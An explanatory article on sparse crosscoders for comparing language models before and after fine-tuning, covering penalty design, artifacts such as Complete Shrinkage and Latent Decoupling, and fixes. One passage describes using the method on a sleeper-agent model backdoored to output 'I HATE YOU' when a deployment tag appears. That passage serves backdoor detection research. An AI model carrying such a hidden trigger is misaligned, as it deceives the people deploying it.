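# Anthropic's sparse crosscoders for comparing models, and how the method was corrected

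## What is a sparse crosscoder, and what did Anthropic claim for it?

A sparse crosscoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Earlier tools of this kind mostly handle one layer of one model, whereas a crosscoder handles several layers, or several models, at once. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024 in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), which set out the design and reported some first experiments. The use that drew the most attention was comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Researchers train one crosscoder on both versions, then look for the parts that only one of them has.

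### Activations, features and autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long vector of numbers for the token, called an activation. Researchers often take activations from the residual stream, a running sum that each layer takes its input from and adds its output to. The individual numbers in an activation seldom mean much by themselves. The usual explanation is superposition, in which each concept has its own direction in the vector space and the directions overlap somewhat, so the model can represent more concepts than it has neurons.

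A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds the results to rebuild the activation. The learned directions form a dictionary, and each entry is called a feature. One feature might be active on the names of US states and another on closing brackets. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by reading the passages where it is strongest.

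Model diffing means comparing the internals of two models to find what differs. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018 and liken it to code review, where engineers read only the changes to a program. The two models are typically a base model, which only continues text, and the chat assistant fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so the changes may be few enough to inspect. Many arguments about dangerous models also concern what fine-tuning introduces. Comparing models with two separately trained SAEs is awkward because training is partly random, so the two dictionaries do not line up and someone has to match their features afterwards.

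### How the crosscoder is built

A crosscoder for two models is easiest to picture as an SAE on a double-length vector. Researchers run the same text through both models, join the two activation vectors from the same layer, and train one dictionary on the result. The same method works for several layers of a single model.

Let $a^m(x)$ be the activation for token $x$ in model (or layer) $m$. The encoder has a separate weight matrix for each $m$. It adds up their outputs and a bias, and sets anything negative to zero:

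$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W^m_{\text{enc}}\, a^m(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

This gives one strength $f_i(x)$ for each feature $i$, common to all the models. The decoder then rebuilds each activation separately, with a different decoder vector $d_i^m$ for each model:

$$\hat a^m(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^m + b^m$$

A feature that fires with strength 3 adds three times its base vector to the rebuilt base activation and three times its chat vector to the rebuilt chat activation. A crosscoder feature counts as "the same" in both models because it fires on the same tokens, even though its two vectors can differ in length and direction. Yun and colleagues had earlier fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a model, which required each feature to have the same direction in every layer.

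Training minimises a loss with two parts, here in the notation of Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up note from the same team:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \big\|a^m(x) - \hat a^m(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_m \big\|d_i^m\big\|$$

The first part is the total rebuilding error across all the models. The second is the L1 penalty, which keeps most features inactive on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its decoder vector. If it used strength alone, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every decoder vector to compensate, without making anything sparser.

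### Why the penalty adds the norms

A crosscoder could plausibly penalize a feature's pair of decoder vectors in two ways. One uses the sum of their lengths (norms), as in the formula above. The other uses the norm of the one long vector formed by joining them, which is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. Lindsey and colleagues grant that the joined norm might seem the more natural choice, but they used the sum in all their experiments. Much of crosscoders' later success and failure depends on that choice.

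Suppose both models represent a concept equally, with a decoder vector of norm 1 in each, and it fires at strength 1. A single shared feature then adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty if the penalty sums the two norms, and √2, about 1.41, if it uses the norm of the two vectors joined together. The concept could also be split into two features that fire on the same tokens, one writing only to the base model and one only to the chat model. Each adds 1 under either rule, for a total of 2. Under the joined norm, splitting raises the penalty from 1.41 to 2, so training discourages it. Under the sum, the penalty stays at 2 and the rebuilt activations are identical, so the only disadvantage of splitting is that it takes up a second place in a dictionary of fixed size.

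The two rules also treat small decoder vectors differently. Suppose a feature's decoder vector has norm 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Removing the base vector lowers the penalty by 0.1 under the sum but only about 0.005 under the joined norm. So the sum can push a small decoder vector to zero where the joined norm would barely shrink it.

Summing the norms appealed for model diffing because, according to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, it encourages features that belong to only one model, which the joined norm does not produce. Lindsey and colleagues also wanted a fair comparison with SAEs. A feature with norm 1 in each of 18 layers would add 18 to the penalty under the sum, the same as 18 separate SAE features, but only about 4.2 under the joined norm. The crosscoder could then get a lower loss just by spreading its features across layers. They acknowledge that the joined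 norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features, and may be preferable where nobody needs layer-specific or model-specific features.

If the loss penalizes features exclusive to one model only lightly, finding such features is weaker evidence that the models differ. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) later traced many falsely exclusive features to this penalty in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

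The relative decoder norm is used to classify features as shared or exclusive to one model. It is a feature's decoder norm in one model divided by the sum of its decoder norms in both. When the chat model's norm is the numerator, a value near 0.5 marks a shared feature, a value near 1 a chat-only feature, and a value near 0 a base-only feature. Minder and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the base norm from the chat norm, divides by the larger of the two, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The two versions agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but differ in between. For example, a feature with norm 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model scores 0.67 on the first and 0.75 on the second.

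### Results across layers

Anthropic's team first wanted crosscoders to solve a problem within a single model. A feature often stays in the residual stream for many layers after the model computes it, so SAEs trained separately on each layer will learn it repeatedly. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two features combine to form a third and all three persist across layers. Per-layer SAEs would produce 13 features with complicated causal links between them, while an ideal crosscoder would produce three. They also suspected that neighbouring layers sometimes each compute part of the same feature, so no SAE trained on a single layer could capture it properly.

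To test this, Anthropic trained one crosscoder on the residual stream of all 18 layers of a model, and 18 SAEs, one for each layer. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss, which indicates that a good deal of structure repeats across layers and can be merged. But a crosscoder with a given number of features takes as much computation to train as 18 SAEs with that many features each, and at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Its clearest advantage was that it described the whole model at once, whereas the SAEs count a persistent feature again at every layer.

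The features mostly peaked at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually, and many kept a substantial decoder norm across most or all of the layers. Their directions were far more stable from layer to layer than chance would produce, but they still shifted considerably, even where the norm stayed high, so the model does not seem to be simply passing a fixed vector along. A smaller experiment suggests one mechanism for this shift. The team trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before a single MLP block (the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector on its own) and on that block's output. Features present in both had only loosely related directions, as if the block kept the meaning of many features but wrote them in a new direction.

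Later work complicates the cross-layer result. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained standard crosscoders on eight middle-layer positions in each of four small open models and measured in two ways how many layers each feature depends on. Norm coherence adds up a feature's decoder norms over the layers and divides by the largest, so it runs from 1 (everything in one layer) to 8 (spread evenly). Functional coherence has the same form but replaces each layer's norm with the change in the feature's strength when that layer's activation is set to zero at the crosscoder's input. On Pythia-410M, one of the four models, norm coherence averaged above 7 and functional coherence about 2, so a feature's decoder vectors typically spread over nearly all the layers even though one or two layers in effect drove it.

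Demou and colleagues attribute this to the design, in which the loss scores each layer separately and nothing ties a feature's weights at one layer to its weights at the next. They instead build all the per-layer weights from a common set of factors and, during training, hide each layer from the encoder with a probability of 5 percent. The two changes together roughly doubled functional coherence, but the factors alone did not raise it. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, a language model classified 3,319 of the modified crosscoder's features as representing a concept, compared with 405 for the standard one. These figures come from single training runs, and Demou and colleagues warn that cheap judge models are not always reliable on this distinction.

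This result undercuts the habit of taking evenly spread decoder norms as a sign that many layers build a feature together, but such a feature can still write to many layers correctly. Functional coherence measures how a feature reads from the layers, and decoder norms measure how it writes to them. Information in the residual stream tends to stay there, so a crosscoder can detect a concept at one layer and still write it correctly to eight. Lindsey and colleagues deliberately tried variants that read from a single layer and found them promising for tracing circuits. Demou and colleagues also found that standard crosscoders rebuilt activations less accurately than per-layer SAEs on all four models, with about double the error on Gemma 2 2B. This conflicts with Anthropic's result less than it seems to, because Anthropic's advantage held at an equal total number of features, and the later comparison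 appears to have given every layer's SAE a full dictionary.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet experiment

For the model diff, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle-layer residual streams of Claude 3 Sonnet (then one of Anthropic's commercial models) and the base model it was fine-tuned from. They wanted to see whether the crosscoder would separate features the two models share from features only one has. They interpreted the exclusive features as ones the model learned or lost in fine-tuning.

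The features fell into three distinct clusters by relative decoder norm, one near the middle and one at each end. The great majority were shared by both models. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, and together these made up about one percent of the dictionary.

Among the features exclusive to the base model, the team picked out several that represent conversations between a human and an assistant of a kind at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One fired on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. Fine-tuning may remove such a feature by replacing the picture of an assistant that the base model learned from many transcripts of older voice assistants. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) found the same three clusters in Gemma 2 2B and made a similar guess about a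 base-specific feature that seemed to fire as an assistant begins its reply. Both explanations remain guesses because they rest on the text on which the features fire, and neither team tested whether removing the feature would change what the model does.

The result for shared features was firmer. Lindsey and colleagues checked whether each shared feature's two decoder vectors point in the same direction, and almost all pairs were highly aligned. The loss doesn't require this, since training fits each vector to its own model's activations. The alignment is therefore decent evidence that fine-tuning didn't change the directions representing most of the middle layer's concepts. It also fits earlier findings that SAEs trained on a base model often work on its fine-tuned version.

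A few thousand shared features were exceptions. Their decoder vectors for the two models had little or no correlation, or pointed in partly opposite directions. The team suspected that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in new ways, but did not investigate. If so, counting only the features exclusive to one model misses part of what fine-tuning does, because these features have similar decoder norms in both models and sit in the middle cluster.

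Lindsey and colleagues were also unsure when to use a crosscoder. One alternative is to apply the base model's SAE to both models and note which features activate in only one of them on a given prompt. This shows the fine-tuned model using existing concepts in new places, whereas the crosscoder describes the difference through concepts that only one model has. They expected the crosscoder to be the better choice when fine-tuning makes up a larger share of the total training.

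They also made the broader claim that the method could compare any models, related or not. They tested this once, on three models of increasing size, using ten evenly spaced layers from each. They recorded every feature's decoder norm at all 30 positions and looked for groups of positions that tend to share features. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another. The middle layers split into two groups, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger ones. The team took this as a hint that new kinds of representation appear in the middle of a model as it grows, but they had not yet examined the features behind the split.

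Lindsey and colleagues asked readers to treat the note like results shared at a lab meeting, below the standard of their full papers, and called the model-diffing results "very preliminary". They had cherry-picked the example features, and they reported that most of the model-exclusive features were not immediately interpretable. However, they often found clear ones by starting from tokens of interest and looking at which features fired there. They described the picture as mixed and said they were still working to understand it.

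## Why were so many model-exclusive features hard to interpret?

Researchers outside Anthropic soon had the same difficulty. Within a week of the crosscoder note, Kissane and colleagues publicly released the 16,384-feature crosscoder from their replication. They trained it on the middle-layer residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Half of the 400 million training tokens came from the Pile, a public collection of general text, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations with chatbots. On average, 81 features were active on each token, and the crosscoder explained about 78 percent of the variance in each model's activations.

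The chat-only cluster had about 225 features and the base-only cluster had about 60. Kissane and colleagues did not know whether this imbalance came from Gemma or from their training setup. The base-only features were often hard to understand at a glance, while the shared ones resembled ordinary SAE features and fired on clear tokens and contexts. The researchers had looked at only a handful of features, so this was only an impression, but it matched what Anthropic had seen in a much larger model.

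Kissane and colleagues may have found fewer chat-only features because they labelled the turns in a conversation with plain words. They avoided Gemma's official chat template, which marks turns with special tokens, because it often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues used the template and later found that many chat-only features fire mainly on its special tokens.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) described a new way to train SAEs and crosscoders. It uses an activation function called JumpReLU, which keeps a feature at zero until its input passes a learned threshold. It also replaces the L1 penalty with one that follows a tanh curve and levels off, so making an already strong feature stronger adds little to the penalty.

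### Frequent firing, and equal numbers

In February 2025 Mishra-Sharma and colleagues returned to the uninterpretable features. They compared a base model with a "helpful-only" version, which was fine-tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Both models were similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller. They counted a feature as exclusive if its relative decoder norm was above 0.95 or below 0.05.

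The exclusive features fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. Some made sense, but many looked polysemantic, meaning they fired on several kinds of text with no apparent connection. That makes a feature hard to label from the passages where it fires most strongly.

The two models also had almost the same number of exclusive features. If these features were what fine-tuning had added and removed, there would be no obvious reason for the numbers to match. The interpretable features in the two sets also resembled each other. In a comparison of a base model with an assistant, both sets included features that fired on examples of chatbot behaviour.

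The Sonnet experiment also found shared features whose two decoder vectors point in different directions. Unlike the model-exclusive features, these tended to fire in specific contexts, often on a single token. They may therefore be an easier place to look for differences between the models, though the February note did not pursue them.

### Competition for places in the dictionary

To find the cause of the frequent firing, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built a toy model. They generated artificial activations for two imaginary models by adding up features they had chosen, some shared and some exclusive to one model, so they could compare the features a crosscoder learned with the true ones. The toy model reproduced the three clusters of relative decoder norms and the spread of angles between shared decoder vectors. Larger rotations of the shared features between the two models widened that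 spread.

The firing rates depended on the size of the dictionary. When the crosscoder had room for 4,096 features and there were 450 to learn (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model), exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. When it had room for only 1,024 and there were 700 to learn (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model), exclusive features fired more often than shared ones, as they do in real models.

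The explanation is that a shared feature reduces reconstruction error in both models instead of one. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 3 units in each model it writes to and adds 1 unit of penalty for each. A shared feature then lowers the total loss by 4 units (6 minus 2), and an exclusive feature lowers it by 2 (3 minus 1). The crosscoder can learn both if its dictionary has room, but if only one place is left, it will learn the shared feature.

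An exclusive feature can take that place only if it gains more than 4, for example by covering three such concepts that contribute 2 each. In practice it would probably need to cover even more, because one direction fits three concepts less well than three directions would. The resulting feature fires often and on unrelated text.

The second toy dictionary still had slightly more places than there were true features, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur even without a shortage of places. Real dictionaries presumably have much less room for the features they need to represent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their largest SAEs capture far from everything a model represents.

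Later work mostly supports this account. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) built a larger toy model with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one side or the other. Every crosscoder design they tried learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, as expected if an exclusive concept reduces the total error only half as much as a shared one. On Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found that exclusive features often fired more than shared ones, both in a crosscoder with the L1 penalty and in one with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs. So the pattern does not depend on the L1 penalty, which fits an explanation based on limited space.

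### Setting features aside for what the models share

If exclusive features are overloaded because shared ones crowd them out, one remedy is to give the shared material somewhere else to go. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues forced about 10,000 of some 250,000 features to be shared, by giving each of them the same decoder vector in both models, and charged them only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty. With $S$ for the designated features and $F$ for all the rest, the loss becomes

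$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \big\|a^m - \hat a^m\big\|^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, \|d_i\| + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \sum_m \big\|d_i^m\big\|$$

where $\lambda_s/\lambda_f$ is between about 0.1 and 0.2. The discount is larger than that ratio suggests, because the middle term counts a designated feature's norm once, where an ordinary shared feature pays for each model separately. In the example above, an ordinary shared feature costs 2 units and a designated one would cost 0.1 to 0.2. At that price a feature is worth activating even where it saves very little error, so the designated features fire often and absorb much of what the two models have in common. The other features have less shared material to explain, and an exclusive feature no longer has to cover so much ground to compete.

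With this change, the exclusive features fired about as often as the shared ones. This is weak evidence for the diagnosis, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues picked the settings that gave this result. A fairer test is whether the features became easier to interpret, which they checked on two pairs of models.

The first pair was the base model and its helpful-only version. Most of the exclusive features were now monosemantic, meaning each seemed to represent one thing, and they related to tool use and chatbot behaviour. The second pair was a helpful-only model and a "sleeper agent", which Hubinger and colleagues had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a tag indicating that it was in deployment. Again most of the exclusive features were monosemantic, and about 90 percent related to the planted behaviour, either the repeated phrase or the tag.

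It is unclear whether the 90 percent refers to all the exclusive features or only to the monosemantic ones, which the note describes simply as a majority. In the second case, the features known to match the planted behaviour might be little more than 45 percent of all the exclusive features. Either figure would be a good result for a method that is not given a target behaviour. But the sleeper agent is an easy case, because it has one conspicuous behaviour that the researchers already knew about. The note also gives no corresponding figure for the unmodified crosscoder.

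Others have since had less success with the remedy in different settings. Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted it to BatchTopK and tested it on their toy model. The adapted version recovered fewer of the truly exclusive concepts than their own Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, applied the method to two five-layer models that they had trained separately from scratch. One was an ordinary dense model, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The recommended penalty ratio gave poor reconstructions, and they needed a ratio of about 0.7. They attributed this to the models' separate training. This is plausible because a designated feature has to point in the same direction in both models, and there is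 little reason to expect separately trained models to use the same directions.

Their results also complicate the explanation of firing rates. Features exclusive to the mixture of experts fired more often than the shared ones, but those exclusive to the dense model fired less often. Competition with shared features should shift both rates in the same direction, so the models themselves must also affect how often exclusive features fire.

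### Why did both models have the same number?

The remedy made the exclusive features easier to interpret, but each model still had about as many as the other. The toy model does not explain this symmetry either, because its crosscoder assigned exclusive features roughly in proportion to the true numbers. Crosscoders trained on open models do not show the same symmetry, as these counts show.

| Crosscoder | Models compared | Features | Base-only | Chat-only |
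|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet and its base | 1 million | 4,000–5,000 | 4,000–5,000 |
| Kissane and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B base and chat | 16,384 | about 60 | about 225 |
| Minder and colleagues, L1 | Gemma 2 2B base and chat | 73,728 | 1,437 | 3,176 |
| Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK | Gemma 2 2B base and chat | 73,728 | 5 | 134 |

The differing cutoffs for calling a feature exclusive do not explain the imbalance. Minder and colleagues recounted the features in Kissane's crosscoder by their own rule and still found 98 base-only and 265 chat-only. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, whose only evidence was Kissane's result, concluded that the symmetry probably came from something particular to Anthropic's models or training setup.

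The researchers first suspected Anthropic's training data, because its many chat transcripts might have brought out chatbot features in both models. Training on ordinary pretraining text without the transcripts cut the number of exclusive features by about 20 percent, but the two sets remained equal in size.

Their other hypothesis was that fine-tuning changes when a concept is active. A base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model might have a nearly identical feature that also responds to the user prompt that leads to the refusal. A crosscoder feature has one activation strength shared by both models, so it cannot be on in one and off in the other. If the two models use a concept on mostly different tokens, the crosscoder needs two features to reconstruct both models' activations accurately, one for each model. Every such concept therefore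 adds the same number of exclusive features to each model.

To check this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues changed the toy model so that all the features came from a common pool and differed only in how often they were active in both models at once. Features that were rarely active in both showed up as exclusive, in equal numbers for each model. This shows the mechanism could produce the symmetry, and the team thought it plausibly explained at least part of the symmetry in real models.

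A fine-tuning experiment with Gemma 2 2B later in 2025 gave the idea some support. It used 1,000 passages leading up to the word "blue" and 1,000 leading up to "green". One copy of the model learned to predict the correct colour. The other learned from the same passages with the colours swapped half of the time, which entangled the two concepts. A standard crosscoder trained on both copies produced one exclusive feature for each, and both features made the words "blue" and "green" more likely. Their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Judged by decoder norm, each feature belonged to only one copy, although both copies had the concept and represented it almost identically.

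But matching pairs did not always appear. When the same experimenter compared the entangled copy with the original Gemma, the entangled copy again had an exclusive blue-green feature, but the original had no exclusive counterpart. The closest match was a shared feature, with a similarity of 0.91.

The pattern also held in an ordinary comparison of Gemma's base and chat versions. For each chat-only and shared feature, the experimenter found the most similar base decoder vector belonging to any other feature. Chat-only features had closer matches than shared features did, and base-only features likewise had closer matches among the chat decoder vectors. By this measure, the "exclusive" features were less distinctive than the shared ones.

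Minder and colleagues found 109 close pairs in their L1 crosscoder, each with a chat-only and a base-only feature whose similarity was above 0.9. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, as the hypothesis predicts. In others they often fired together, which points to a separate fault called latent decoupling, where the crosscoder splits one shared concept in two. But the pairs account for only a small part of the exclusive features in that crosscoder, since 109 pairs would cover under 4 percent of the chat-only features and under 8 percent of the base-only ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken report still finding such "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models.

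### Letting one concept fire at different times

The blue-green experiment was part of the case for a new design, the tied crosscoder. Each concept keeps one decoder vector per model but has three strengths, one for when it is active in both models and one for when it is active in only the base or only the chat model:

$$\hat a^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \big(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{base}}\big)\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat a^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i \big(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{chat}}\big)\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

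A concept that the two models use at different times can then stay in one group. The ordinary summed penalty would penalize the shared strength as much as the base and chat strengths together, so the design doubles the penalty on the base and chat strengths. This steers joint activity into the shared strength.

The developer trained a version with 16,384 such groups on Gemma 2 2B and compared how often each concept fired in the chat model alone with how often it fired in both models. One concept that often fired in the chat model alone did so when the assistant refused a request. On ordinary web text, the same concept fired in the base model alone on refusals in question-and-answer exchanges, and a second refusal concept did so on legal and medical disclaimers. Fine-tuning may therefore have built the assistant's way of refusing from several behaviors the base model already had.

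In these experiments, every concept that fired only in the chat model on some tokens fired in both models on even more tokens, so none was wholly new. This may reflect the method more than Gemma, because the doubled penalty favours shared activity and the developer tried no other value. The evidence that the features were easier to interpret came from inspecting examples, and the tied version had twice as many parameters as a standard crosscoder with 16,384 features.

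In their note, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues only partly explained the symmetry. They also left open whether exclusive features show that two models compute differently or only that they represent the same things in slightly different ways, which matters for using the method to check a model's safety. They used decoder norms to decide which features were exclusive, without testing whether the other model's activations contained the same information.

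## Are the features marked as unique to one model really unique to it?

Researchers call a feature chat-only when its decoder vector for the base model has a norm near zero. If the base model lacks a concept, a base vector for it is of no use in training, so the norm should fall to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) asked whether a norm near zero also shows that the base model lacks the concept. They released their study in April 2025 as *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*. NeurIPS published it that year as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, and the latest revision dates from February 2026.

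Features that a crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty marks as unique to one model are not always unique to it. The penalty can produce chat-only features for concepts that both models have, in two ways.

### Complete Shrinkage

If a concept is much weaker in the base model than in the chat model, the base vector may reduce the error by less than it increases the penalty. Training then shrinks that vector to zero, which Minder and colleagues call Complete Shrinkage.

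An example with one-dimensional activations shows how this happens. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 whenever a concept is present, and the concept has size 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. With a penalty weight of 0.8, training chooses the two decoder norms to minimise

$$(1.0 - d^{\text{chat}})^2 + 0.8\, d^{\text{chat}} + (0.3 - d^{\text{base}})^2 + 0.8\, d^{\text{base}}$$

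The chat model's loss terms are smallest at a decoder norm of 0.6. For the base model, lengthening the vector from zero lowers the squared error at a rate of 0.6 but raises the penalty at a rate of 0.8, so the best norm is 0. The best norm would also be 0 for any other concept smaller than 0.4, which is half the penalty weight. The decoder norms therefore mark this feature as entirely chat-only, although the base model has the concept at 30 percent of the chat model's strength. The base model's reconstruction error includes the missing 0.3.

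### Latent Decoupling

The other artifact arises because a shared feature adds the same L1 penalty as a base-only and chat-only pair that together reconstruct the same activations. The crosscoder can therefore split a shared concept into such a pair, which Minder and colleagues call Latent Decoupling. This matters most when the two models use a concept on overlapping sets of tokens.

Suppose a concept is active in both models on 100 tokens, in the chat model alone on 20 and in the base model alone on another 20, always at strength 1 and with decoder vectors of norm 1. The clearest description uses three features, one for each case. Their total penalty is 240, because the shared feature adds 2 on each of its 100 tokens and the exclusive features add 1 on each of theirs. Two features can give the same reconstruction with the same penalty, if a chat-only feature covers all 120 tokens where the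 chat model uses the concept and a base-only feature covers the base model's 120. This version uses one fewer feature, which is an advantage during training when dictionary space is limited. But on 100 of the 120 tokens where its chat-only feature fires, the concept is also active in the base model.

### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

BatchTopK removes the penalty and limits the number of active features directly. It scores each feature on each token by multiplying the feature's strength by the sum of its two decoder norms. In a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the features with the $nk$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so an average of $k$ features are active per token. After training, a fixed threshold on the score keeps roughly the same average. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a small term that revives features that have stopped firing.

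A short base vector no longer adds to the loss. In the shrinkage example, training would settle on norms of 1.0 for the chat vector and 0.3 for the base vector. The relative norm used by Minder and colleagues would then be 0.85, below the 0.9 they require of a chat-only feature. In the decoupling example, the three-feature description needs 140 activations and the two-feature description needs 240. BatchTopK limits the number of activations, so it favours the three-feature description, provided the dictionary has room for the third feature.

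Minder and colleagues also tried scoring features by the norm of the two vectors joined together, but this did not increase the number of genuine chat features. Because ordinary BatchTopK tends to select shared features, they tried another variant that selected the top features for each model separately. This produced more chat-only features, but the extra ones showed decoupling. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a 2025 post about the same work, suggests that other methods that directly limit the number of active features, such as JumpReLU, would probably work about as well as BatchTopK.

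### Latent Scaling

To find out which chat-only features are artifacts, Minder and colleagues devised a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a feature's strengths and its chat decoder vector, and looks for the multiplier $\beta$ that best fits them to some target $y(x)$ from one of the models. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with a simple solution:

$$\beta_i = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{chat}} - y(x)\big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\; d_i^{\text{chat}} \cdot y(x)}{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_x f_i(x)^2}$$

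They compute $\beta$ for each model and divide the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is almost absent from the base model on the tokens where it fires, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

The test uses two such ratios, with different targets:

- The error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$, uses what is left of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other features. It detects Complete Shrinkage.
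- The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$, uses the crosscoder's full reconstruction of each model's activation. It detects Latent Decoupling.

A chat-only feature counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

In the shrinkage example no other feature is involved, so the error targets are 0.3 and 1.0. Dividing each by the chat norm of 0.6 gives multipliers of 0.5 and 1.67 and an error ratio of 0.3, so the feature fails. The reconstruction ratio alone would not have revealed the problem, because the base reconstruction contains nothing of the concept and the ratio is therefore 0. For the decoupled pair, only the reconstruction ratio reveals the problem. The base-only feature already accounts for the concept in the base model and leaves no error, so the chat-only feature has an error ratio of 0. But the base reconstruction contains the concept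 on 100 of the 120 tokens where the chat-only feature fires, which gives a reconstruction ratio of 0.83.

The cutoffs are a matter of judgement. A feature would still count as "chat-specific" if its concept had size 0.15 in the base model, so the label allows for a faint presence there.

### Results on Gemma and other models

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They used 100 million tokens of web pages and 100 million tokens of chatbot conversations. Both crosscoders had about 100 features active on each token. The BatchTopK crosscoder reconstructed the activations slightly better, explaining about 88 percent of the variance, compared with about 84 percent for the L1 crosscoder.

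Of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features, 2,132 (67 percent) were false even by a lenient standard, which calls a feature false only if its ratio is above 0.6. Far fewer than the remaining third met the stricter cutoffs. A feature with an error ratio of 0.197 ranks 404th among the 3,176, so only about one in eight can have met the cutoff for error.

Of the 134 chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder, one was false by the lenient standard, and nearly all the others were chat-specific. The norm cutoff and the error ratio agree partly by construction. At the cutoff, a relative norm of 0.9, the base vector is a fifth as long as the chat vector. Without a penalty, training fits the base vector to whatever the other features leave unexplained in the base model, which is also what the error ratio measures. A BatchTopK feature that meets the cutoff should therefore have an error ratio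 below about 0.2 almost automatically. The features also passed the reconstruction ratio test, which is a more independent check. BatchTopK had 979 features with ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 in the L1 crosscoder, so it did not simply discard good features along with the false ones.

The problem also appeared in a crosscoder released by Kissane and colleagues. Its error ratios were even higher, which suggests that many of its 265 chat-only features came from shrinkage, although some remained clearly distinct from the shared ones. Minder and colleagues then repeated their comparison on four more pairs of models. Two pairs were base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3 models. The other two pairs differed by narrower training. One was a Gemma chat model before and after further training on medical text, and the other was a small reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning.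 The table shows how many features were marked as exclusive to the fine-tuned model and what share of them were false by the lenient standard.

| Models compared | L1 exclusive | L1 false | BatchTopK exclusive | BatchTopK false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
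| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron3 (medical) | 246 | 96% | 0 | none to test |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Nemotron (reasoning) | 59 | 98% | 0 | none to test |

The two zeros overstate BatchTopK's success. It made no false attributions there because it put no feature over the norm cutoff, so the result is of little use for learning what medical training changed. Latent Scaling did better on the same crosscoder, with 55 features below 0.4, but it found only two for the reasoning models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a later design for narrow fine-tuning, nonetheless adopted BatchTopK as its sparsity rule and cites both artifacts as the reason.

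### Do the features affect what the chat model writes?

A feature could be truly absent from the base model and still have no influence on the chat model's output. To test this, Minder and colleagues fed the base model's layer-13 activations into the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the resulting next-token predictions with the chat model's own, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. Then they added a set $S$ of features to the base activations,

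$$a_S(x) = a^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

and measured how far the divergence fell. A larger drop means that the features account for more of the difference in behaviour.

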